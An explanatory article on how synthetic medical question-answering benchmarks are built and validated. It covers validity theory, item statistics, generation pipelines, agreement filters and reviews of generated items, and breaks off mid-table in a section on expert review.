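# Synthetic benchmarks for medical question answering: what generated questions measure and how they are validated

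## What a synthetic medical benchmark is and what makes a test valid

A synthetic medical benchmark is a test for medical AI whose questions came from a language model, a template or a simulator. The term still applies if doctors later reviewed or corrected the questions. Like any benchmark, it is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI systems and compare the share each one gets right. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text and are the technology behind chatbots.

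*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found that 31.2% took at least some of their questions from a language model. A high score on generated medical questions may mean that a model knows medicine, or only that it is good at answering the kind of question language models write. People who build exams for humans have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

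### The parts of an item

Test-makers use the word "item" for one question together with its answer options and its recorded correct answer. Here is an invented one:

> A 34-year-old woman has had fatigue, constipation and a weight gain of 5 kg over six months. Her skin is dry and her pulse is 54/min. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a low level of free thyroxine. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
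>
> A. Graves disease
> B. Hashimoto thyroiditis
> C. Major depressive disorder
> D. Pituitary adenoma

The text above option A is the stem, which consists of a short patient case, called a vignette, and a closing question, called the lead-in. Option B is the key, the option recorded as correct. The other three options are distractors, and each one matches a particular mistake. Depression would explain the fatigue but not the hormone levels. Graves disease makes the thyroid overactive, so thyroxine would be high. A pituitary adenoma can leave the thyroid understimulated, but then thyroid-stimulating hormone would usually be low or normal. A distractor "functions" if some test-takers choose it, and has no effect on the test if none do.

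The US National Board of Medical Examiners publishes a guide for writing such items (NBME, 2021). According to the guide, distractors need not be wholly wrong, as long as experts would agree that the key is better. The options should all give the same kind of answer to the lead-in, so that a reader can rank them on one scale. Under the guide's "cover-the-options" rule, someone who reads only the stem should usually be able to produce the answer. The thyroid item passes, since a doctor would think of Hashimoto thyroiditis before seeing the list. A lead-in such as "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?" fails because it can't be answered without the options.

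### Three sources of items

Medical benchmarks get their items from examinations, from generators or from clinical practice.

The best-known examination benchmark is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) assembled its 61,097 items from medical licensing tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 items, of which 1,273 form the test set that most later papers report results on. Its stems are long, averaging about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words), and many require the test-taker to work out the diagnosis and then choose a treatment or name a mechanism.

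*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger and its questions are much shorter. It contains 193,155 four-option items in 21 subjects, with stems of about 13 tokens, drawn from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice material for them. The 6,150 test items come from one national exam, AIIMS PG, and the 4,183 development items from another, NEET PG. The remaining 182,822 items, about 95% of the total, come from mock tests and online practice series.

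MedQA also includes practice questions. Jin and colleagues describe their collection as a mix of real and mock examinations, and the websites they list for the English items are all exam-preparation services (MedBullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio). Later papers often describe the English part simply as questions from the US licensing examination. To stay within fair use, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one distractor at random from each English item, leaving four. Pal and colleagues removed questions that relied on images or tables, as well as those containing any word from a list that included "graph", "map" and "India".

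Medical licensing questions are artificial even when nobody has modified them. The writer chooses a point to test, invents a patient or simplifies a case to fit it, leaves out most of what a real chart would contain, and makes up the wrong answers. When researchers compare generated questions with "real" ones, "real" can therefore mean either that a person wrote the question to test doctors or that the question comes from an actual patient for whom somebody had to decide what to do. MedQA questions are real only in the first sense. "Human-written" is a clearer term for the first sense and "clinical" for the second, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

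Clinical items start from hospital records or from questions patients have asked. *LiveMedBench* (Yan and Li, 2026), for example, gathers cases every week from online medical communities and grades a model's answers against criteria extracted from physicians' replies. Examinations are still the more common source, however. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Of these, 60% used public benchmarks built from examinations and 40% used hospital data.

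Generated questions can fall anywhere in this division, depending on their source material. A language model can write an item from a textbook chapter, an old examination question or a patient's notes. All three count as synthetic here, although items written from notes retain some connection to a real case.

### Why researchers generate items

One reason is that the public examinations have become too easy. In 2020 the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the English MedQA items correctly. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, both scored 94.7%. Each missed fewer than 70 of the 1,273 items, which leaves few items to distinguish strong models, and some of those may have faulty keys. Researchers call this saturation, and its extent varies by benchmark. In *Medmarks*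 (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 benchmarks, the tested models averaged 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a harder examination set. The shortage of difficult items is therefore a reason to write new ones, but not necessarily to have a machine write them.

The second reason is contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and found that 49 had no safeguards against this. A model that can browse the web can also find the answers online during the test, a problem that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines on MedQA and other medical benchmarks.

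It is less clear how much contamination inflates scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four, which suggests memorization, although distinctive options can also reveal the question. But accuracy held up on the questions that the models could not reconstruct, so memorization does not seem to be the main reason for their scores. Yan and Li found that 84% of 38 models did worse on cases posted after the models' training data ended, and they interpreted this as confirmation of widespread contamination. Part of the drop could instead occur because newer cases may depend on newer medical knowledge. Yan and Li themselves describe changing medical knowledge as a problem for static tests.

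New questions help with contamination only until they are published, after which they are as exposed as MedQA. A model that has memorized an examination bank may also reproduce parts of it when someone asks for a "new" question.

Cost is another motive for generating questions. The NBME's guide describes item writing as work for trained faculty and review committees, and it recommends that a written test typically have 100 or more items to give a reproducible score. A language model can draft thousands in an afternoon, which shifts the expense from writing items to checking them. A developer who skips the checking saves money but loses the part of the process that made human-written items trustworthy.

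Privacy is another reason to use synthetic questions, since invented patients have no privacy to protect. Hospitals are often reluctant to share real records for fear of breaking privacy rules, as Alaa and colleagues note. When researchers do use restricted data, others cannot repeat the test. Warner and colleagues make that complaint about MedHELM, a large benchmark suite that relies mostly on restricted datasets.

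Existing benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. Chen and colleagues judged 37 of their 56 benchmarks insufficiently diverse or representative. MedQA covers English and Chinese, and MedMCQA is in English. Someone who wants to test a model in Swahili, or on one narrow specialty, will find little or nothing in either, but a generator can produce questions on request. Filling these gaps may be the strongest reason to generate questions, but such questions are also the hardest to check, because a language or specialty with no item bank may also have few reviewers.

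### Content, criterion and construct validity

None of these motives shows that the resulting score means anything, which is a question of validity. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic treatment of validity, sets out the kinds of evidence that can support an interpretation of a score. It dealt with personality and ability tests for people.

Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an independent measure of something that matters, called the criterion. Investigators assess it by correlating the scores with that measure. The evidence is "predictive" if the criterion is measured later and "concurrent" if it is measured at about the same time as the test. For a medical benchmark, the obvious criterion is accuracy on actual patient cases, and Alaa and colleagues have tried that comparison for MedQA using hospital records.

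Content validity is how well a test's questions cover its subject. Cronbach and Meehl describe establishing it by defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. This is unusually feasible in medicine, which already has detailed catalogs of diseases, drugs and procedures. But benchmark developers often don't use them. Half of the 56 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues audited did not align with any formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases.

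Construct validity is needed when no single measurement or complete list of items can define the attribute being tested, as with clinical reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct. The investigator proposes an explanation for the differences in scores, derives predictions from it and checks them. If a test measures anxiety, its scores should rise with other signs of anxiety and should not vary with, say, social class.

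A criterion can also turn out to be worse than the test it was used to validate. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with what felt hot. It later proved more consistent than touch and fitted a physical theory, so people now trust it over touch. A generated benchmark could in principle also prove better than a licensing examination, so if the two rank models differently, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

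Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later argued in *Validity* (1987) that there is only one kind of validity, construct validity, and that it needs several lines of evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he wrote that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Coverage and prediction still count, but as evidence for or against a particular interpretation of the scores.

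Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone concludes from its scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on generated endocrinology items. Someone might conclude that it would do well on more items from the same generator, that it would pass an endocrinology examination, or that it can help a doctor with a patient. The first conclusion needs very little evidence and the last needs a great deal. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, and that 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

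Correlation with other benchmarks is a popular form of evidence that a test is valid, but it is not enough alone. Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both requirements to language models. Discriminant validity matters because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things at once. A generated medical benchmark might therefore rank models much as MedQA does while measuring little that is specifically medical, and a mathematics test might produce a similar ranking.

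### Two ways for a test to fail

Messick names two threats to a score's meaning. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means the scores partly reflect something other than that ability. Messick says both occur in every assessment, so it is more useful to ask how much of each a test has.

Suppose a language model had written the thyroid item above and a thousand more like it. The item is narrow because somebody has already ordered the right blood tests, whereas a doctor facing a tired patient has to think of the thyroid first, ask about constipation and ignore the three other complaints on the chart. The item also does not test treatment or follow-up. A thousand similar items would make the score more precise, but they would not test a broader range of skills. Human-written examinations share much of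 this problem, so agreement with them cannot reveal it.

Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score. Messick calls the kind that raises it construct-irrelevant easiness. One source is a clue in the format. If the generator had written option B as "Hashimoto thyroiditis with autoimmune destruction of thyroid tissue" and kept the others to two or three words, a test-taker could answer correctly by picking the longest option. Boston University's *Best Practice MCQ* (2025) tells item writers to look for grammatical and formatting clues and to keep options similar in length. Experiments with an invented organ, the Glianorex, are designed to detect this kind of easiness, since nobody can have learned any medicine about it. Messick's other source is familiar material, as when a musician "sight-reads" a piece already learned. Contamination gives a language model the same advantage, because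 the model has already seen the test material in training.

Construct-irrelevant difficulty, which lowers scores, is also easy to produce. If the generator had recorded option D as the key, every model that answered the endocrinology question correctly would have lost a mark. Grading can also introduce this difficulty. Warner and colleagues noticed early on that their software marked correct answers wrong because models did not follow the required format, so they rewrote the grader to accept the letter, the full text of the option or both. Irrelevant easiness and difficulty can offset each other in the total score, so a benchmark with many giveaway options and many wrong keys could still yield a plausible 80%.

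What counts as irrelevant depends on the claim, and Messick concedes that this is contentious. Ruling out three wrong options is a relevant skill if the claim is that a model would pass a multiple-choice examination, but it distorts the score if the claim is that the model can diagnose, because real patients do not come with a list of four possible answers.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

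Some faults show up in the pattern of answers, before anyone has an outside criterion. Suppose ten students take a 20-item test that includes the thyroid item. Here they are in order of total score:

| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 19 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Option chosen | B | B | B | B | D | B | C | B | D | D |

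The difficulty index is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly:

difficulty index = number correct / number of test-takers = 6 / 10 = 0.60

A higher item difficulty index means an easier item, so *Relations of the Number of Functioning Distractors With the Item Difficulty Index* also calls it the "ease index". *Item Analysis of Otorhinolaryngology (ENT) Multiple-Choice Questions in an Internal Assessment* classifies items above 0.70 as easy and those below 0.30 as difficult.

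Discrimination is how well the item separates strong from weak test-takers. *Effectiveness of a Numerical Problem-Solving Module in Enhancing Renal Physiology Comprehension* uses a common method that compares the top 27% of students with the bottom 27%. With H correct answers in the top group, L in the bottom group and N students in the two groups together:

discrimination = 2 × (H − L) / N

For ten students, 27% rounds to three. All of the top three chose B, and one of the bottom three did, so discrimination is 2 × (3 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. An alternative uses everyone and correlates success on the item with the total score:

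r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean total of the students who got the item right, M₀ is the mean total of those who got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the totals, and p is the difficulty index. In the example, the formula gives (15.3 − 10.0) / 4.07 × √0.24, or about 0.64. *Inclusion of MCQs written by radiology residents in their annual evaluation* treats values above 0.20 as good.

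Suppose the recorded key were D by mistake. Three students would count as correct, none of them in the top group and two in the bottom group, and discrimination would fall to −0.67. When weak students beat strong ones on an item, the key is the first thing to check. Discrimination is therefore useful for machine-written items, whose keys may be unverified, but it requires test-takers of varied ability. When an item is saturated, meaning every student or model answers it correctly, H equals L and discrimination is zero.

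Nobody in the table chose option A. A usual rule counts a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of test-takers pick it, so for these students the item really had three options. That matters for guessing. Someone who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option items right on average. The standard correction is:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The formula assumes that a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. The expected score is then k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula. With four options, a score of 60% becomes 47% and a score of 25% becomes zero. If only three of the options are plausible, 60% becomes 40%. The 36.7% that Jin and colleagues reported for MedQA in 2020 falls to about 16%, while the 2026 score of 94.7% falls only to 93%. Jin and colleagues also deleted one distractor from each question,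 which raised the chance score from 20% to 25%.

The assumption is crude, since test-takers can often rule out an option or two, and a formatting clue raises their odds further. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options and asked for free-text answers, the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The formula's correction for blind guessing among four options lowers 82.3% only to 76.4%, so luck accounts for about six of the 31 points. The other 25 must come from something else the options supply, from stems that make little sense without them, or from stricter grading of free text.

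## How generated clinical questions are made

Methods of generating clinical questions differ mainly in where they get the correct answer. An expert may supply it in advance, a simulator may assign it, or a language model may take it from a document or a doctor's reply. Each source introduces different errors, some of which are easy to catch later. Others pass every check because the checks rely on the same source.

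### Templates

Test-makers used computers to generate questions well before language models could write them. In automatic item generation, which the measurement researcher Mark Gierl and colleagues applied to medical exams, experts first describe how they would solve one type of problem. They list the possible diagnoses, the findings that distinguish them, and the values each finding can take. They then write a question with blanks, and a program fills the blanks with every combination the experts allow.

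The thyroid item shown earlier could become a template with blanks for age, sex, symptoms and hormone levels. Four ages, two sexes, six sets of symptoms and three hormone patterns would give 144 items. The hormone pattern determines the correct answer. High thyroid-stimulating hormone with low thyroxine means Hashimoto thyroiditis, the reverse means Graves disease, and low levels of both suggest a pituitary disorder. If the experts forget to link the symptoms to the hormones, the program will produce dozens of items in which a patient with an overactive thyroid is steadily gaining weight. A reviewer who reads the rules can correct this mistake in all the items at once. However, the items are so repetitive that all 144 test little more than three would.

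emrQA, a 2018 dataset of questions about hospital records, also came from templates. Its makers filled question patterns with details that annotators had already marked in the records. Bai, Harrigian and colleagues (2024), in *Give me Some Hard Questions*, judged the results too uniform and unrealistic for their own experiments.

In one study, GPT-4o and Llama 3 tended to reuse a radiology report's wording when asked to write questions from it. If a report notes "limited assessment for free air", a model might ask "What is the assessment of air?", which anyone can answer by matching words. A doctor would be more likely to ask about a perforated bowel, and the answerer would have to know that free air in the abdomen can be a sign of one. Telling the models to avoid the report's words produced more of these harder questions. Newer models may copy less.

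Bai and colleagues generated questions to use as training material. They trained small question-answering systems on these questions and tried them on two test sets. Doctors wrote the questions in one set, RadQA, without seeing the findings they would be asking about. On that set, systems did better after training on questions that avoided the report's words. In the other set, MIMIC-QA, a model generated 975 of the 1,287 questions. On that set, systems did better after training on questions that simply began with different words. Bai and colleagues trace this to MIMIC-QA's generator, which its developers had trained to vary how its questions began. Scores on MIMIC-QA therefore partly reflected how closely the training questions resembled that generator's output.

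### Patients simulated from disease statistics

One method is to generate patients with a simulator before writing any questions. Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) used this method in *DDXPlus* to create roughly 1.3 million patients, covering 49 diseases that involve cough, sore throat or breathing problems. The disease statistics came from a database that the telemedicine company Dialogue had compiled from more than 20,000 medical papers.

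For each patient, the program draws an age, a sex and a region (based on recent travel), then a disease, and then the symptoms and medical history. In probability notation:

p(patient) = p(age) × p(sex) × p(region) × p(disease | age, sex, region) × p(findings | disease, age, sex)

The last term is a product of separate probabilities, one for each finding, because the database seldom records which findings occur together. Suppose half the patients with a disease have both fever and chills, and the other half have neither. The simulator will give both symptoms to only a quarter of patients and just one symptom to half. Each patient looks plausible alone, so a doctor who reviews cases one at a time is unlikely to notice the error.

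The simulator also changes how common diseases are. Colds and other upper respiratory infections, viral sore throat and anemia would otherwise have made up more than half the cases, while the rarest diseases would hardly have appeared. Fansi Tchango and colleagues therefore capped yearly rates at 100% and raised any below 10% to 10%. This provides enough cases of each disease to test, but knowing which diseases are common helps much less on DDXPlus than in a clinic.

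Each patient has whatever disease the simulator assigned, so the recorded disease can't be wrong in the usual sense, but the findings may not be enough for anyone to identify it. Fansi Tchango and colleagues therefore ran each patient's findings through Dialogue's own rule-based diagnostic program, which returns a ranked list of possible diseases, and discarded patients whose assigned disease was missing from the list. This removes unsolvable cases, but it also removes cases that a good doctor could have solved but the program missed. The check is likely to miss errors in the database, because the program uses the same database as the simulator.

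DDXPlus, which later benchmarks have built on, contains coded findings instead of prose. *CLIMB* (2026) combines DDXPlus records, of which it counts 1,292,579, to make patients with several conditions at once. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the findings into things a patient might say. It takes the patient's opening complaint from the "initial evidence" field in DDXPlus, which holds a yes-or-no finding that the simulator picked at random. A simulated patient with pneumonia may therefore open with a finding that would never have sent a real person to a doctor, however well the language model words it.

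### From a guideline sentence to an item

When a language model writes from a document, the document supplies the answer. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, used this approach at the UK Health Security Agency to build PubHealthBench, a set of 8,090 seven-option items on British public health guidance. Suppose one of the agency's documents contained this sentence:

> Children with diarrhoea or vomiting should stay away from school until 48 hours after the last episode.

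A sentence in a source document can become a question only if the passage containing it is selected. Harris and colleagues collected 1,150 documents, split them at their headings into 20,488 pieces, and had a language model discard the pieces that made no public health recommendation. After they also dropped the longest pieces, 7,946 remained. If the model wrongly discarded a piece, the later steps could not reveal the mistake, because they examine only the pieces that were kept. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exceptions. The question generator also received the neighboring pieces, but this helps only if the exception is in one of them.

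Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then wrote two items for each piece. Its instructions were to list the important points, list the context a reader would need, and only then write a stem, a key and six distractors. From the sentence above it might produce this:

> According to UK guidance, how long should a child with diarrhoea or vomiting stay away from school?
>
> A. Until 24 hours after the last episode
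> B. Until 48 hours after the last episode
> C. Until 72 hours after the last episode
> D. Until 5 days after the last episode
> E. Until 7 days after the last episode
> F. Until the child has finished a course of antibiotics
> G. Until a stool sample tests negative

The most common fault in a question stem is missing context. For example, a question based on UK guidance may have no single answer if the stem omits "according to UK guidance", because other countries may have different rules. A second model can often catch this if it is given the question without the source passage, but is more likely to miss it if it sees both.

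The answer key could also come from a misreading of the passage, such as "48 hours after symptoms begin", which a checker with the passage should catch. No later step would catch a mistake in the guidance itself, because they all treat the document as correct. Guidance also changes. Harris and colleagues removed items from withdrawn documents, but if a rule were revised, an old item would have a wrong key until somebody rechecked it.

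Distractors are the hardest part to get right. The generator has to write wrong options that seem plausible to an expert, but the more plausible an option is, the more likely it is to be correct. Option G shows this problem, because health officials do ask for negative samples from some young children with dangerous strains of *E. coli*. When people later reviewed PubHealthBench, most of the faulty items they found had a distractor that was as good as the answer marked correct.

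The process doesn't need a real document. The questions about the invented Glianorex came from a textbook that a language model had itself written.

### Why agreement filters lose hard items

A developer with thousands of candidate items will usually want another model to check them before any person does. *VietMed-MCQ* (Huynh, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 3,190 four-option items on Vietnamese traditional medicine that were filtered this way. Llama 3.1 70B wrote each item from a textbook passage, along with a key, an explanation and a supporting quotation. Qwen2.5 32B, a model from a different developer, then received the passage, the stem and the options, but not the key. An item was kept if Qwen chose the recorded key and the quotation appeared word for word in the passage. The filter removed 269 of 3,459 candidates, or 7.8%.

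If Qwen's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong, or it may be right and the item too difficult for Qwen. The filter can't distinguish these cases, so it deletes the item in both.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 candidates:

| Type of item | Candidates | Checker agrees with the key | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 600 | 98% | 588 | 12 |
| Sound and hard | 300 | 70% | 210 | 90 |
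| Wrong key | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

The filter cuts the share of items with wrong answer keys from 10% to 3.6%, as its developer intended. But 102 of the 172 items it removes are sound, and most of those are hard, so the share of hard items among the sound ones falls from 33% to 26%. This makes the benchmark easier and removes some of the items most likely to distinguish between strong models.

The filter removes more of the hard questions when the checker can't see the source passage. With the passage, the checker can easily look up an obscure fact, so the filter mainly risks removing questions that require reasoning beyond the text. Without it, the checker can confirm only what it learned in training. Qwen2.5 32B later scored 64.6% on the finished VietMed-MCQ without the passages. If Huynh and colleagues had withheld the passages during filtering, they would have removed about another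 third of the questions, and Qwen would have scored close to 100% on the rest.

Agreement also misses several kinds of fault. Two models trained on similar text can agree on the same wrong answer. On the school item, a checker would probably choose 48 hours without testing whether option G might also be right. If the key is noticeably longer than the other options, that clue makes agreement more likely, so the filter tends to keep the flawed item. The quotation test is weaker still, as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge, because it shows only that the quoted words exist, not that they support the key.

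The filter also can't detect errors in the textbook. In one sample item from VietMed-MCQ, the correct treatment for an excessively large scrotum in a baby, according to the answer key, is to soak it in warm water and burn mugwort. Both models had the same passage, so their agreement shows that the key matches the book, but it isn't evidence that the remedy works. Matching the book may be enough for a test of traditional medicine.

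Harris and colleagues filtered PubHealthBench by asking Llama 3 70B to flag items with unclear stems, unclear options, wrong keys or more than one correct answer. The filter didn't depend on agreement about the answer. They first tried it on items from an early version of the pipeline, about 16% of which were faulty. The model flagged 44% of all the items, and about 8% of the rest were faulty, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the flagged items were sound.

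Harris and colleagues argue that such losses are acceptable because a generator can always write more questions. If the flagged items are harder than average, though, their replacements may be easier. By the final version the generator had improved, and the filter removed only 1,226 of 15,666 candidates. PubHealthBench is still easy. Warner and colleagues found that models averaged 83.1% on it, the highest mean of any benchmark in their multiple-choice and automatically scored group. Filtering may have contributed, but questions based on plain official guidance were likely to be easy anyway.

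A developer could send disagreements to a doctor instead of deleting them. This would keep hard questions but add back some of the cost that generation was meant to save.

### What the manual reviews establish

Harris and colleagues had people review a random sample of 800 PubHealthBench items, about a tenth of the total. They judged 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1% to 7.3%. In the full set that would be about 445 items. The boundary is partly a matter of opinion. When two experts classified 150 items from the early pipeline, they agreed on 81%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39. (Kappa discounts the agreement that chance would produce, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement.)

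Across 21 models, scores on the full set had a correlation above 0.99 with scores on the 760 reviewed items in the test set, and a rank correlation of 0.98. The two scores differed by less than one percentage point on average.

The close agreement between scores on the reviewed sample and on the whole benchmark shows that 760 items are enough to estimate a model's overall score, so developers can save money when testing expensive models. It isn't strong evidence that the unreviewed items are sound, because the reviewed items were a random sample and the headline scores include those that reviewers had judged invalid. For a model with a true score of 85%, drawing 760 items at random would shift the score by about one point on average, which is what Harris and colleagues observed. They would have found much the same agreement if nobody had read the sample, or if half the items in both sets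 had been faulty.

Harris and colleagues also report the models' scores with the invalid items removed, which is a better test. Every model's score rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points (GPT-4.5 went from 92.9% to 94.2%), but the order hardly changed, so the faults that reviewers could see had little effect on the ranking. Models also chose the answer recorded as correct on about 60% of the invalid items, which makes sense if most of those items had two good answers.

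Reviewing the questions can't remove the help that models get from seeing answer options. When Harris and colleagues took away the options and asked for free-text answers, the best score, from OpenAI's o1, was 74%, down from 92%. Llama 3.3 70B, which had written the questions, fell from 87% to about 41%. Whether a model has an advantage on multiple-choice questions it wrote, known as self-bias, is a separate question. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some of the fall reflects stricter grading, because another model graded the free-text answers and marked down extra statements that conflicted with the guidance.

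For VietMed-MCQ, one medical expert and four students reviewed 500 of the finished items. They accepted 471 and flagged the other 29 (5.8%), 21 for minor wording changes and 8 for possible substantive problems. An item needed three of the five votes to be accepted, so the students could outvote the expert. Huynh and colleagues used the review only to measure quality and removed no items. At the same rate, the full set would contain about 50 items with possible substantive problems.

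Reading items one at a time also can't reveal patterns across the set, so neither Qwen nor the reviewers could have caught the uneven answer key in VietMed-MCQ. Option B was correct for 50.3% of the items and option D for only 7.2%, so a model that always chose B would have scored about 50%. A quick count of the keys reveals the pattern, and Huynh and colleagues found it and shuffled the options before testing any models. They set the difficulty labels from features such as question length and the density of medical terms, then adjusted the proportions by hand, so a "hard" item isn't necessarily one that many test-takers get wrong.

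### Real cases rewritten by models

LiveMedBench bases its cases on real people's medical problems instead of having a model invent them. Yan and colleagues collect discussions from two English and two Chinese medical sites that include a reply from a verified physician. Qwen3 4B, a small language model, extracts the patient's story, the question and the doctor's advice. A larger model, gpt-oss 120B, checks the advice against retrieved guidelines and papers and rejects the whole case if any piece of advice contradicts them. Qwen then confirms that every extracted detail appears in the original discussion and writes the final case.

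The last check is for invented symptoms, a risk whenever a model rewrites a case. Missing information is harder to deal with. The larger model lists the facts needed to answer the question, and a case can pass with only slightly more than half of them. The physician may have handled the missing facts by asking a follow-up question or making a reasonable guess.

The veto on contradicted advice has the same problem as an agreement filter. It removes doctors' mistakes, but it may also remove cases where a doctor had good reason to depart from the guidelines, which are often the interesting ones. Yan and colleagues also exclude discussions that depend on images, which must rule out many skin problems.

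There are no answer options. Instead, Qwen3 4B turns the doctor's advice into a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry positive or negative points, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a model's answer meets. The score is:

score = total points for the criteria met / total positive points available

Scores below zero count as zero. Suppose a rubric for a stomach illness gives 5 points for identifying norovirus, 5 for recommending fluids and −4 for suggesting antibiotics. An answer that identifies norovirus, doesn't recommend fluids and suggests antibiotics scores (5 − 4) / 10, or 10%.

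The rubric has the same limits as the doctor's reply it is based on. If the doctor gave sound advice but left out a second reasonable option, a model that offers that option gets no credit for it. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, the highest of the 38 models that Yan and colleagues tested. It probably lost some points for poor medical advice and others for not mentioning something that one doctor happened to write. Two physicians checked 50 cases with 292 criteria, which is under 2% of the 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria.

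### Conversations graded by rubrics

Language models generated most of the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, and physicians wrote the rubrics. *Dissecting HealthBench* warns that the synthetic conversations may lack the idioms, changes of subject and unexpected worries found in real transcripts. The rest of HealthBench includes physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers (red teaming) and conversations adapted from health searches.

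Clinicians can rate how realistic the generated material is. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) uses a five-point scale for both generated patient profiles and conversations, and the top score means that a clinician couldn't tell them from real ones. But even perfect scores wouldn't show whether the generator had produced the right mix of conversations.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer health questions from six benchmarks. Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from MedRedQA, a collection of about 5,100 real forum posts. HealthBench and two sets of questions about wearable devices together contributed only nine, although HealthBench alone is about as large as MedRedQA. Forum users aren't typical patients, but the contrast suggests that people who plan simulated conversations can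 leave out things that real users bring up.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one point matters more than another, and without formally linking them to medical evidence. GAPS instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines. This makes the grading more consistent and easier to trace, but it brings back the problems of the guideline pipeline, since a mistake in reading the source can become a grading rule. Physicians' judgment also has some value where guidelines don't cover a case or don't fit the patient.

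OpenAI moved away from synthetic conversations for its newer HealthBench Professional. According to *MDIA* (2026), it selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot. About a third of the tasks come from red teaming, and OpenAI oversampled the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on this set, and physicians' own written answers scored 43.7. Because the selection deliberately favors difficult tasks, these scores don't estimate how often either would be right in ordinary use. The original HealthBench remains in use, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists both sets among the company's health evaluations.

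Even when a benchmark uses real conversations and physicians' rubrics, the software that runs the test can contain mistakes. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question. *MDIA* found that OpenAI's reference code gave the model only the last message, but its answers were graded against the rubric as if it had received the earlier context too.

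## What expert reviewers and student examinees show

Medical schools compare generated items with human-written ones because they want help writing their exams. In some studies, experts review the items. In others, students answer both kinds without knowing which are which. Student trials are rarer, but they have revealed weaknesses that experts missed.

### An expert review of GPT-4's items

In *QUEST-AI*, Bedi, Fleming and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a sample item from Step 2 of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which tests clinical knowledge, and asked it to explain why the correct answer was right and the other options were wrong. They then gave it the item and the explanation and asked for a new item in the same style. This produced 50 items, which they mixed with 50 official sample items. The work dates from 2023, so its error rates are out of date.

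Three physicians and two medical students answered all 100 items and guessed where each came from. They guessed correctly 51.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.1% to 57.5%), which is about the 50% expected from random guessing.

The three physicians then checked the generated items, this time with reference materials. All three accepted 32 of the 50, and the other 18 (36%) were each rejected by at least one physician. Of these 18, nine had more than one correct answer, six had the wrong answer key and three had no correct answer.

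That is a high rate of faulty items for a set that nobody could identify by its style. But the physicians never checked the 50 official items in the same way, so there is no comparable rate for those. The standard was also strict, since one physician's objection was enough to count an item as faulty. If the physicians had objected independently, each would have needed to reject only about 14% of the items to produce a combined 36%. Some objections were probably matters of opinion, and a similar review of the official items would probably have produced a few as well.

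Bedi and colleagues also tested whether other models could find the faults. Five open models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, answered every generated item, and the system flagged an item if even one of them disagreed with the key. This is a strict version of the agreement filter described earlier:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one physician rejected it | 15 | 3 |
| All three physicians accepted it | 10 | 22 |

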